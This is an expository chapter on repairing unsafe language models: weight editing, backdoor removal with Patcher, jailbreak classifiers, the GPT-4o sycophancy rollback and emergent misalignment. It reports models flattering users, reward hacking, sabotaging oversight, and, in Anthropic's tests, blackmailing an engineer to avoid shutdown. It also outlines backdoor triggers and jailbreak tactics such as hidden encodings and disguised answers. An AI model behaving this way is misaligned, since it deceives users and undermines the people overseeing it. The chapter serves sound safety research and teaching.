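Some harmful answers come from a wrong fact, such as a drug's outdated maximum dose, and refusing to discuss the drug would be a poor repair. *Model editing* changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one subject. The developer supplies the subject (the drug), the relation (its maximum daily dose) and the new answer (40 mg).

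Editing methods differ in how they find the change. ROME looks for the activations in the middle layers that matter most to the old answer, then alters the weights of one nearby layer:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here W is a table of weights, v matches the activation pattern the subject produces, and u supplies the new answer. Other subjects produce different patterns, so in theory the change hardly affects them. MEMIT spreads many such edits over several layers. MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to turn an ordinary training step into a narrow edit.

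*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out the three standard tests for an edited model. The model should give the new answer to the original question (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generalisability), and its answers to unrelated questions should not change (locality).

These tests leave out a great deal because facts depend on one another. If the maximum daily dose drops from 200 mg to 40 mg, the number of 20 mg tablets allowed per day should drop from ten to two. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named such consequences *ripple effects* and introduced a set of test questions, RippleEdits, to measure them. The leading methods often changed the edited fact without changing the facts that followed from it. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), questions that required combining two facts were the hardest, and performance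 fell further as the number of steps grew. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

A patient is more likely to ask how many tablets he can take than to ask for the maximum daily dose in milligrams. So even after an edit that passed all three standard tests, the assistant could still give him the old, dangerous answer.

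Later work found that even the basic success rates had been overstated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of six methods for correcting a model's wrong answers, drawn from 19,249 ordinary factual questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average was 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat answered as it would for a real user. The best method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%, ROME reached 58.5%, and the worst method reached 1.2%.

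Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. They used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct tokens so far and asks only for the next one. If the right answer has four tokens and the model gets the first one wrong, the tester puts in the correct first token and the model may then complete the other three. The answer scores 75%, even though a real user would have received a wrong answer. The earlier tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid cases where the model gave the right answer and then went on to give a wrong one.

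Rewording the question lowered the figures further. After a ROME edit, Llama-2 answered the edited question correctly 58.5% of the time and a paraphrase of it 41.1%. Single edits did little damage to unrelated answers, but after 1,000 edits in a row, average success was only about 10%.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) offers an explanation for such fragile edits. Its tests negated some questions so that the edited answer was no longer correct, but edited models still gave that answer almost as often as before. The edits had apparently linked certain words to a certain answer without changing what the model could work out about the subject. If an edit about a drug's approved uses behaved this way, a model asked what the drug must never be used for could give the same list of approved uses.

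In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) tested small open models on facts that nobody had edited. After making 1,000 edits, Anand gave the models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, some correct and others outdated or misleading. When each question came with one document of each kind, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after a cautious form of fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned version's MMLU score had not changed. Random changes to the weights, of about the same size, did almost no harm by the paper's main measure.

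That test is harsher than normal use, where documents seldom conflict so directly. But many assistants depend on retrieved documents, and a developer might well combine the two repairs by editing some doses and supplying an up-to-date drug reference for the rest. After enough edits, the model could become less likely to use the reference.

Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried ended up no better than guessing on MMLU, using settings that the methods' developers had published, but the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%. This doesn't contradict the 10% that Yang and colleagues found, because Anand's measure only compared how likely the model was to give each of two candidate answers. A model can pass that test even when it is useless for anything else. Editing may still suit a developer with one wrong fact to correct, provided the developer tests the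 result in real conversations, but it looks like a poor way to handle a steady stream of complaints.

### Working from one report

Steering and prefixes required 1,500 prompts or a safer model, but a developer may have only a single complaint. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) start from one harmful answer and access to the model's weights. They study backdoors, in which an attacker slips examples into the fine-tuning data so that a secret phrase, usually "Current year: 2026" in their tests, switches off the model's refusals. Without the phrase, the model refuses harmful requests normally, so the developer sees a strange failure and doesn't know what caused it.

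Patcher first looks for the tokens in the reported prompt that did most to produce the answer. It takes L, the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, and measures how sharply L changes when the embedding e of each token i changes slightly:

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

It then splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring ones as the suspected phrase. In the main tests, this found more than 90% of the phrase's tokens, along with a few that weren't part of it.

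Next, Patcher inserts the suspected phrase at random places in 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse these requests with and without the phrase. Two further terms in the training objective penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, one on 150 harmless prompts and one on harmful prompts without the phrase.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across five kinds of backdoor. Accuracy is how often the model correctly judges whether a film review is positive, which is its ordinary task in this test.

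| Repair | Harmful requests with the phrase that succeed | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Fine-tuning on the one report | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| Weight editing with ROME | 92–97% | 93–94% |
| Weight editing with MEND | 95–99% | 91–94% |
| Learned prefix | 20–96% | 90–94% |
| Patcher | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| Patcher without the phrase in its training examples | 88–96% | 92–93% |
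| Patcher without the two penalties for drifting | 1–5% | 49% |

The prefix method of Arif and colleagues left the success rate at 90% or more for four of the five backdoors, so its clean results on models that comply with nearly everything did not carry over to models with a hidden trigger.

Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning overfits, meaning that it suppresses the reported case but leaves the mechanism in place. In their comparison, though, the number of training examples seems to have mattered less than whether those examples included the cause. The fine-tuning they tested used one example, the reported request with the secret phrase removed. The model already refused harmful requests without the phrase, so this training could hardly have broken the link between the phrase and compliance. Patcher failed in the same way when the team left the phrase out of its training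 examples.

The last row resembles the AST results. Without the two penalties, the model learned to refuse the harmful requests but did no better than chance at classifying reviews into two categories. The full version avoided this problem. However, the team measured side effects mainly by accuracy on set tasks, and the harmless neighbours in *PatchBench* would be a harder test.

A planted phrase is also an unusually simple cause of failure. Half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments served to plant it, and every successful attack contained it. Patcher may help with natural failures that depend on one detail, such as the normal laboratory results that made the crisis banner disappear in the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues. It has less to find when the cause is spread across the whole request, or when the model fails regardless of wording. A developer then needs more examples of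 the failure than users have reported, and usually gets them by attacking the model, then trains it on the attacks that succeed.

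## Repairing a model by attacking it and training on what is found

*Adversarial patching* means finding failures by deliberate attack, then training or filtering against what the attacks reveal. The attackers may be employees, paid outsiders or users who post their tricks online. Developers mostly use it against jailbreaks, though it would also work on dangerous dosing answers. One round goes like this:

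1. A tester or user gets the assistant to produce something harmful, and the developer confirms it.
2. The developer groups the failure with others that work the same way, such as prompts that hide a request in a code.
3. A language model writes hundreds of variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests.
4. The developer trains a safety classifier, or the assistant itself, on these variants and on harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to block everything.
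5. The developer tests the result on variants that it kept out of training, and on more harmless requests.

Most of the published work trains a classifier in step 4, because a developer can update a small one every week. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a large model's own defences are often months behind the latest attacks.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If a prompt goes into training and its French translation goes into the test, a good score may only show that the classifier recognises the topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open safety classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes how to avoid this by putting each prompt, its rewordings, its translations and its harmless counterpart either all in training or all in the test.

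Anthropic went through such a round in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

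The 99% applies to one technique. The announcement gives no figure for other ways of getting the same help, or for the increase in false alarms. The failure was probably not very dangerous, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them.

### New variants and new kinds

A new variant of an attack uses a known trick with different details. If the developer has trained against requests hidden in one code, a request hidden in another code is a variant. A new kind of attack uses a trick that was missing from training, such as spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages. Variants are nearby failures, and a good patch ought to stop them. A high score on variants is weak evidence that the model will resist new kinds of attack, but developers can easily report the score as if it covered both.

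*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential test of the whole loop. Attackers had publicly broken several promising defences within hours of their release. The team proposed that developers should learn to block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a perfect defence.

They tested six known attack strategies on three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each with a safety classifier that screened requests. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful example and used a language model to generate up to 1,000 more. They then measured how often the same strategy still worked for harmful requests the defender had not seen, and how often an altered version worked, such as one with a different code or with added misspellings and translations.

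Fine-tuning the classifier worked best of the five defences tested. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. A defence that searched the text for telltale patterns did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than fine-tuning did.

The 93.6% is a good result for variants. Each altered attack closely resembled one in the training data, although Peng and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution", which could suggest new kinds of attack. They did not test a seventh strategy that was absent from the training data.

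Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With the full set of generated variants, that rate fell to about 1.3%. The team had repeated the original examples to match the amount of training data, so the gain came from variety, not quantity. Gao and colleagues' backdoor experiments point to the same conclusion.

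Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and few of them would have looked like an attack. The classifier had also trained on requests from the same collection.

### Attacks that change over months

Piet and colleagues asked how long a jailbreak detector stays useful. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. People had written the jailbreaks by hand, and each works with almost any harmful question. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

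The team then retrained the detector each week on its own labels. The detector labelled new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and the team treated those labels as correct. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. Paying people to label every request would not have improved on the retrained detector's results.

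That is surprising, because a detector trained on its own labels could reinforce its own mistakes. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could nearly always recognise this week's attacks. The detector also had to be accurate at the start. When the team supplied human labels for only the first week, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one that kept receiving human labels.

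The way the team built the data probably made the attacks look more stable than they are. The team made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 texts on one website according to users' votes and pairing them with different harmful questions. Many of the later attacks therefore reused a text the detector had already seen.

When Piet and colleagues tested the same detector on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the data, it caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one type and 14% of the other. If a developer published only the 99.7% figure, which is accurate for past attacks, readers would learn very little about how well the detector would catch future ones.

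The team responded with a second tool that tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. When the model gives a harmful answer, the tool replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others on different subjects and counts how many kinds of harm result. If there are at least five, it reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new type and 79% of the other. It did worse than the self-trained detector on the hand-written jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of the successful ones with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also runs only after the model has produced something harmful, so its main use is to supply step 1 of the next round.

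### Classifiers trained from a written policy

A classifier trained on collected attacks learns what attackers have already done. A developer can instead start with a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how a language model turns this policy into large numbers of training examples. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the policy and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

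Anthropic reports that the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Participants in a public contest to break it found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many harmful requests.

Policy training did not protect it against every new kind of attack either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that succeeded. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, and the classifier that screened requests did not detect it. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked answers without the request.

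Both attacks had exploited the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer. Anthropic fixed the safeguard's design by having one classifier read both together, rather than training the two classifiers on examples of the attacks. Later versions kept this design but used less computation. In the newest, a simple calculation on the model's own activations screens all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier.

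Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a vulnerability is serious if exploiting it produced usefully detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Added computing cost (older version = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
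| Older version, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain, because the newest version's rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older version's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. All three newer versions had lower rates than the older one, which makes some improvement likely. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

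The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over traffic that is mostly unrelated to weapons. A biologist may see far more refusals, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on how the safeguards disrupted independent tests, reports that Fable's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

Some of this over-refusal was deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless and calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then gets answers only to requests in that band. The margin gives some protection against attacks nobody has seen, which training on known attacks cannot do, but it also blocks legitimate users' requests.

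A better policy can reduce how many requests a safeguard diverts. Over several weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology policy to describe permitted uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier that sends biology requests to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of diverted requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The announcement says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

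*HaloGuard 1.0* reports its errors more openly. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories, and for every harmful one a language model also writes harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary. The smaller of its two classifiers trained in eight hours on two processors. On English tests it flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its makers argue that many of the misses were harmless prompts that the tests had mislabelled, such as a request for a joke about men, but they accept nearly all the false alarms as real errors. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because public tests cover more subjects and contain many more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic.

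The classifier was much worse in other languages. It flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Bengali, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The problem began when the developers tried to fix the classifier's failure to catch harmful requests in other languages. They translated their harmful examples but at first did not translate the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm. It even flagged a Chinese sentence about the nice weather. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

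### Estimating what nobody has found yet

After several rounds of patching, a developer will want to know how much it has missed. The rule of three doesn't help here, because it applies when tests find no failures. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking uses the failures that did turn up. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

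P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of failures so far and n₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind.

Suppose the dosing assistant's developer has 200 confirmed reports of dangerous answers and sorts them by cause. *These figures are invented.*

| Reports of the same kind | Number of kinds | Total reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 25 | 50 |
| Three or more | 10 | 110 |
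| All | 75 | 200 |

The estimate is 40/200, so about 20% of the next failures will be of a kind that the developer has never seen. If one of the 200 reports is drawn at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 40 that are the only report of their kind, and so would have looked new if it had arrived last. The chance that the next report will be new is nearly the same.

With only 200 reports, the estimate is rough. A standard formula, which also uses the 25 kinds that appeared twice, gives a 95% range of about 11% to 29%.

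If the assistant would otherwise produce another 200 such failures next month, perfect patches for all 75 known kinds would prevent about 160 and leave 40. If the patches stopped only 93.6% of the failures of known kinds, as the best defence in *Rapid Response* did with altered attacks, about 10 more would get through.

The estimate depends on how the developer defines a kind of failure. If the developer treats each drug as a separate kind, many more kinds will have only one report, and the estimate will be much higher. If it groups all wrong doses together, the estimate will fall close to zero, though the assistant has not changed. The most useful definition is probably a set of failures that one repair would stop, since the developer wants to know how many future failures its present repairs will miss.

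The estimate also doesn't measure how many kinds of mistake remain undiscovered or how bad they are. The missing 20% could be five fairly common kinds or thousands of rare ones, and one of those might be fatal.

Above all, the method assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. That is reasonable for patients, who don't change their questions because the developer has fixed something, but not for attackers. Once the developer blocks the known jailbreaks, people who want harmful help look for others, so nearly every successful attack may be new even though the formula predicted 20%. Someone with a valuable technique also has reason to hide it from the developer, and a hidden technique never appears in the count.

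Paying for reports distorts the estimate in the other direction. If a bounty programme rewards only new discoveries, testers won't submit a second example of a known kind. Most reports will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will be far too high for ordinary users. A developer should therefore calculate separate estimates for accidental failures and attacks, and put little weight on the one for attacks.

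### What repeated patching achieves

The best argument for continual patching is that it makes attacks take more work. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four techniques got usefully detailed answers to all eight weapons questions from the older version, after what the testers reported as an average of 27 hours' work. Only one technique did so against the classifier that read both sides, and it took 100 hours. One case is weak evidence, though, and the only serious vulnerability found in the newest version took 30 hours, although it did not work on all eight questions. A public contest to break Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours, and SC Media reported that it produced no universal jailbreaks and two that each worked on a specific task.

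The attacks that remain may also leave the attacker with a less competent assistant. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with and without the kinds of disguise that got past their older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

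Making attacks expensive to find protects a model less once somebody publishes a technique, because others can copy it for free. The speed of the patch then matters more. If people use a published jailbreak 500 times a day, patching it after two days limits it to 1,000 uses, whereas waiting 40 days for the next version of the model allows 20,000. Peng and colleagues accept that this reasoning works only when each failure does limited harm. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, even a two-day response may be too slow.

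Developers can also decide which attacks to respond to fastest. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four criteria: how much the technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The number of tasks is the most useful criterion for choosing a repair. A technique that works on one task may need only a point patch, but one that works on many probably exploits the way the safeguard works, as the disguised answers did.

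Each patch can block some harmless requests, and these errors add up. If a developer adds a separate filter for each of 50 attacks, and each filter wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 5%. Retraining one classifier on all the attacks, with a fixed limit on false alarms, avoids most of these errors, but the classifier may miss more of the attacks.

The main objection is that no number of patches can show that the design is safe. Each round shows only that the assistant resists the attacks tested in that round, and a determined attacker needs just one that wasn't tested. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Patching is still worthwhile, because partial protection is better than none. But a developer that needs to rule out a particular harm has to withhold the feature or information that makes it possible,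 or change what the model itself tends to do, rather than rely on finding more attacks. Adding a classifier isn't enough, because the model behind it can still write the harmful answer whenever an attack gets past the classifier.

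## Repairs made in training, and how far they spread

A safety classifier can block a harmful answer, but training largely determines how often the model writes one. A developer that retrains a model on a few thousand examples hopes the improvement will extend to other requests. The retraining may also change behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with this problem in April 2025 and has since published measurements of the repair.

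### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, though OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
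|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| April 26–27 | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a longer explanation and promised changes to its release process |

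The update combined several changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures.

For example, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer frankly or flatter him. The primary signal scores the frank answer 10 points higher, and three planned changes each move the scores 4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores 6 points higher with any one change, but with all three the flattering answer scores 2 points higher, and training starts to make flattery more likely. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

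OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A trial with a small group of users went well, but it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. People who enjoy flattery tend to rate it highly, so these measures, much like the new reward signal, could not reliably detect sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

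Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the episode *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. It also notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. The update therefore departed from OpenAI's stated intentions. But its training had favoured sycophancy in every copy of the model, so it looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, a distinction that matters in the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

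### Which steps repaired the design

The emergency change to the system prompt was a point patch, because the weights that caused the problem stayed in use. The rollback is harder to classify. It removed the faulty weights and whatever else the update had added, but OpenAI could still have made the same mistake in its next update. A rollback also can't repair a flaw that was already in the earlier version.

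The changes to the release process were design fixes. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Those rules would have had a good chance of stopping the April update. The company also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, a change closer to the cause of the problem. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, and the reward signal for one such personality later spread the goblins.

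Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how developers train models. OpenAI tried such a change for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. It adds that changing a system prompt has less effect than changing post-training.

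### Sycophancy since the repair

On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is the best evidence that the design fix worked. But OpenAI had trained the models to do well on a sycophancy score. If it used a similar score to measure the result, the models may have partly learned subtler flattery that the score doesn't detect.

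Some users then found GPT-5 too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model warmer, with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI also said in the announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

Independent tests are less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model tested offered more considerations for the user's view than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 could still have improved on GPT-4o, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures. It does suggest that OpenAI's models had no lead over their competitors.

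In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could stay truthful without becoming cold. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user sent five messages, adding pressure in response to the assistant's replies. In one scenario, a worried employee wants help to justify manipulating test data. A judge model gave each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for whether the assistant properly acknowledged the user's feelings and choices.

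Under sustained pressure, the eight widely used models in the test tended to give in to the user. When the team instructed them to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. This side effect resembled over-refusal, because the models treated people who needed sympathy as if they were asking for a lie. Both problems are probably less common in ordinary use, since the scenarios were deliberately difficult and, where possible, the team kept ones that another model had failed.

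Later updates can also reverse progress on related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, but it reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in bad responses in live trials. In April 2025 it also gave more weight to a good trial than to a warning from testers, but the 2026 trials looked for the harmful responses themselves.

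Google's models have been just as uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so the newest generation tested was only back to roughly the level of the first.

Removing the thumbs-up signal would probably not have been enough, because sycophancy has more than one source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from pre-training to release. Every post-trained version dropped answers when the user objected, while models that had only been pre-trained rarely did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that other forms of sycophancy were already common after pre-training, and that validation of users rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference-based reward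 signal. A developer may therefore need to repair several stages of training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can have much stranger side effects than flattery. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named *emergent misalignment*.

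Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect, and training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misaligned answers than training on absurd advice.

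Reinforcement learning produced the same result. The team trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment spread to other subjects even though no one had shown the model an example of a malicious answer. Developers therefore have reason to worry that a flawed reward signal may affect more than the behaviour it scores.

To find out why the change spread, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each tied to a pattern in text. They compared how active the features were before and after training. One feature that became more active usually responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the damaged models' activations made them behave better.

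Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to write as many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

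A little calculus shows why training spreads at all. Let s(x) be the log-probability of the answer the developer wants for request x. A training step moves the weights by η∇s(x), where η is the step size and ∇s(x) is the direction that raises s(x) fastest. For a different request x′, the score changes by approximately

Δs(x′) ≈ η ∇s(x) · ∇s(x′)

If both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, the product is positive and the improvement carries over. If they depend on unrelated weights, the product is close to zero. It can also be negative, and then improving one answer makes the other worse. The formula doesn't include the developer's intentions, so good and bad changes spread in the same way.

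Repairs made in training spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the changes that narrow training caused on training prompts and those it caused on unrelated test prompts. A model's activations before training partly predicted which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. With more work, developers might use such predictions to decide what to retest.

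### Reversing the damage

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead for the same number of steps on correct health advice, unrelated to the original problem, reduced them to 0.5%.

But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The unrelated examples had suppressed the spread without fully repairing the original flaw. A developer who looked only at the 44 general questions would have missed this. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

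Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment. They had caused this one themselves with brief fine-tuning, and they knew what to look for. Sycophancy that developed over several stages of training is likely to be harder to remove.

They also tested how much bad data a training set can contain before the model becomes misaligned. With 6,000 examples of health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared. Suppose the developer of the dosing assistant generates thousands of corrected answers with another model and checks only a few of them. If many of the doses are wrong, the repair could make the assistant worse on subjects other than medicine. The developer could reduce this risk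 with little effort by checking the answers.

### Training in chats and behaviour in agent tasks

Models that cheat in training may still pass the usual safety tests. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 test questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks that a model could complete properly but that earned it more reward if it broke a rule. Violations became frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and the violations carried over to new tasks.

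A repair can therefore succeed in conversation and fail when the model works as an agent, using tools to complete a task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated such a gap at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

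The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some other part of training rewarding the behaviour, because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning and better safety data reduced it further. Where the training gave too little guidance, the model apparently relied on what it had learned in pre-training, including stories about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

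In one simple repair, Anthropic added tool descriptions to its existing safety exercises and varied the system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved faster during training. The more varied training seems to have taught it that the same standards applied outside a plain chat.

How well safety training carries over between agent tasks is still unclear. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that learn from a safe teacher with models that learn from one that ignores safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally well, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new tasks. The paper suggests that this is partly because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, however, reports that learned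 safety behaviour did transfer to new tasks and to changes in what the user had authorised. The setups differ too much to settle the question, so a developer should test a repair on the kinds of task its agents will perform.

### Teaching examples and teaching reasons

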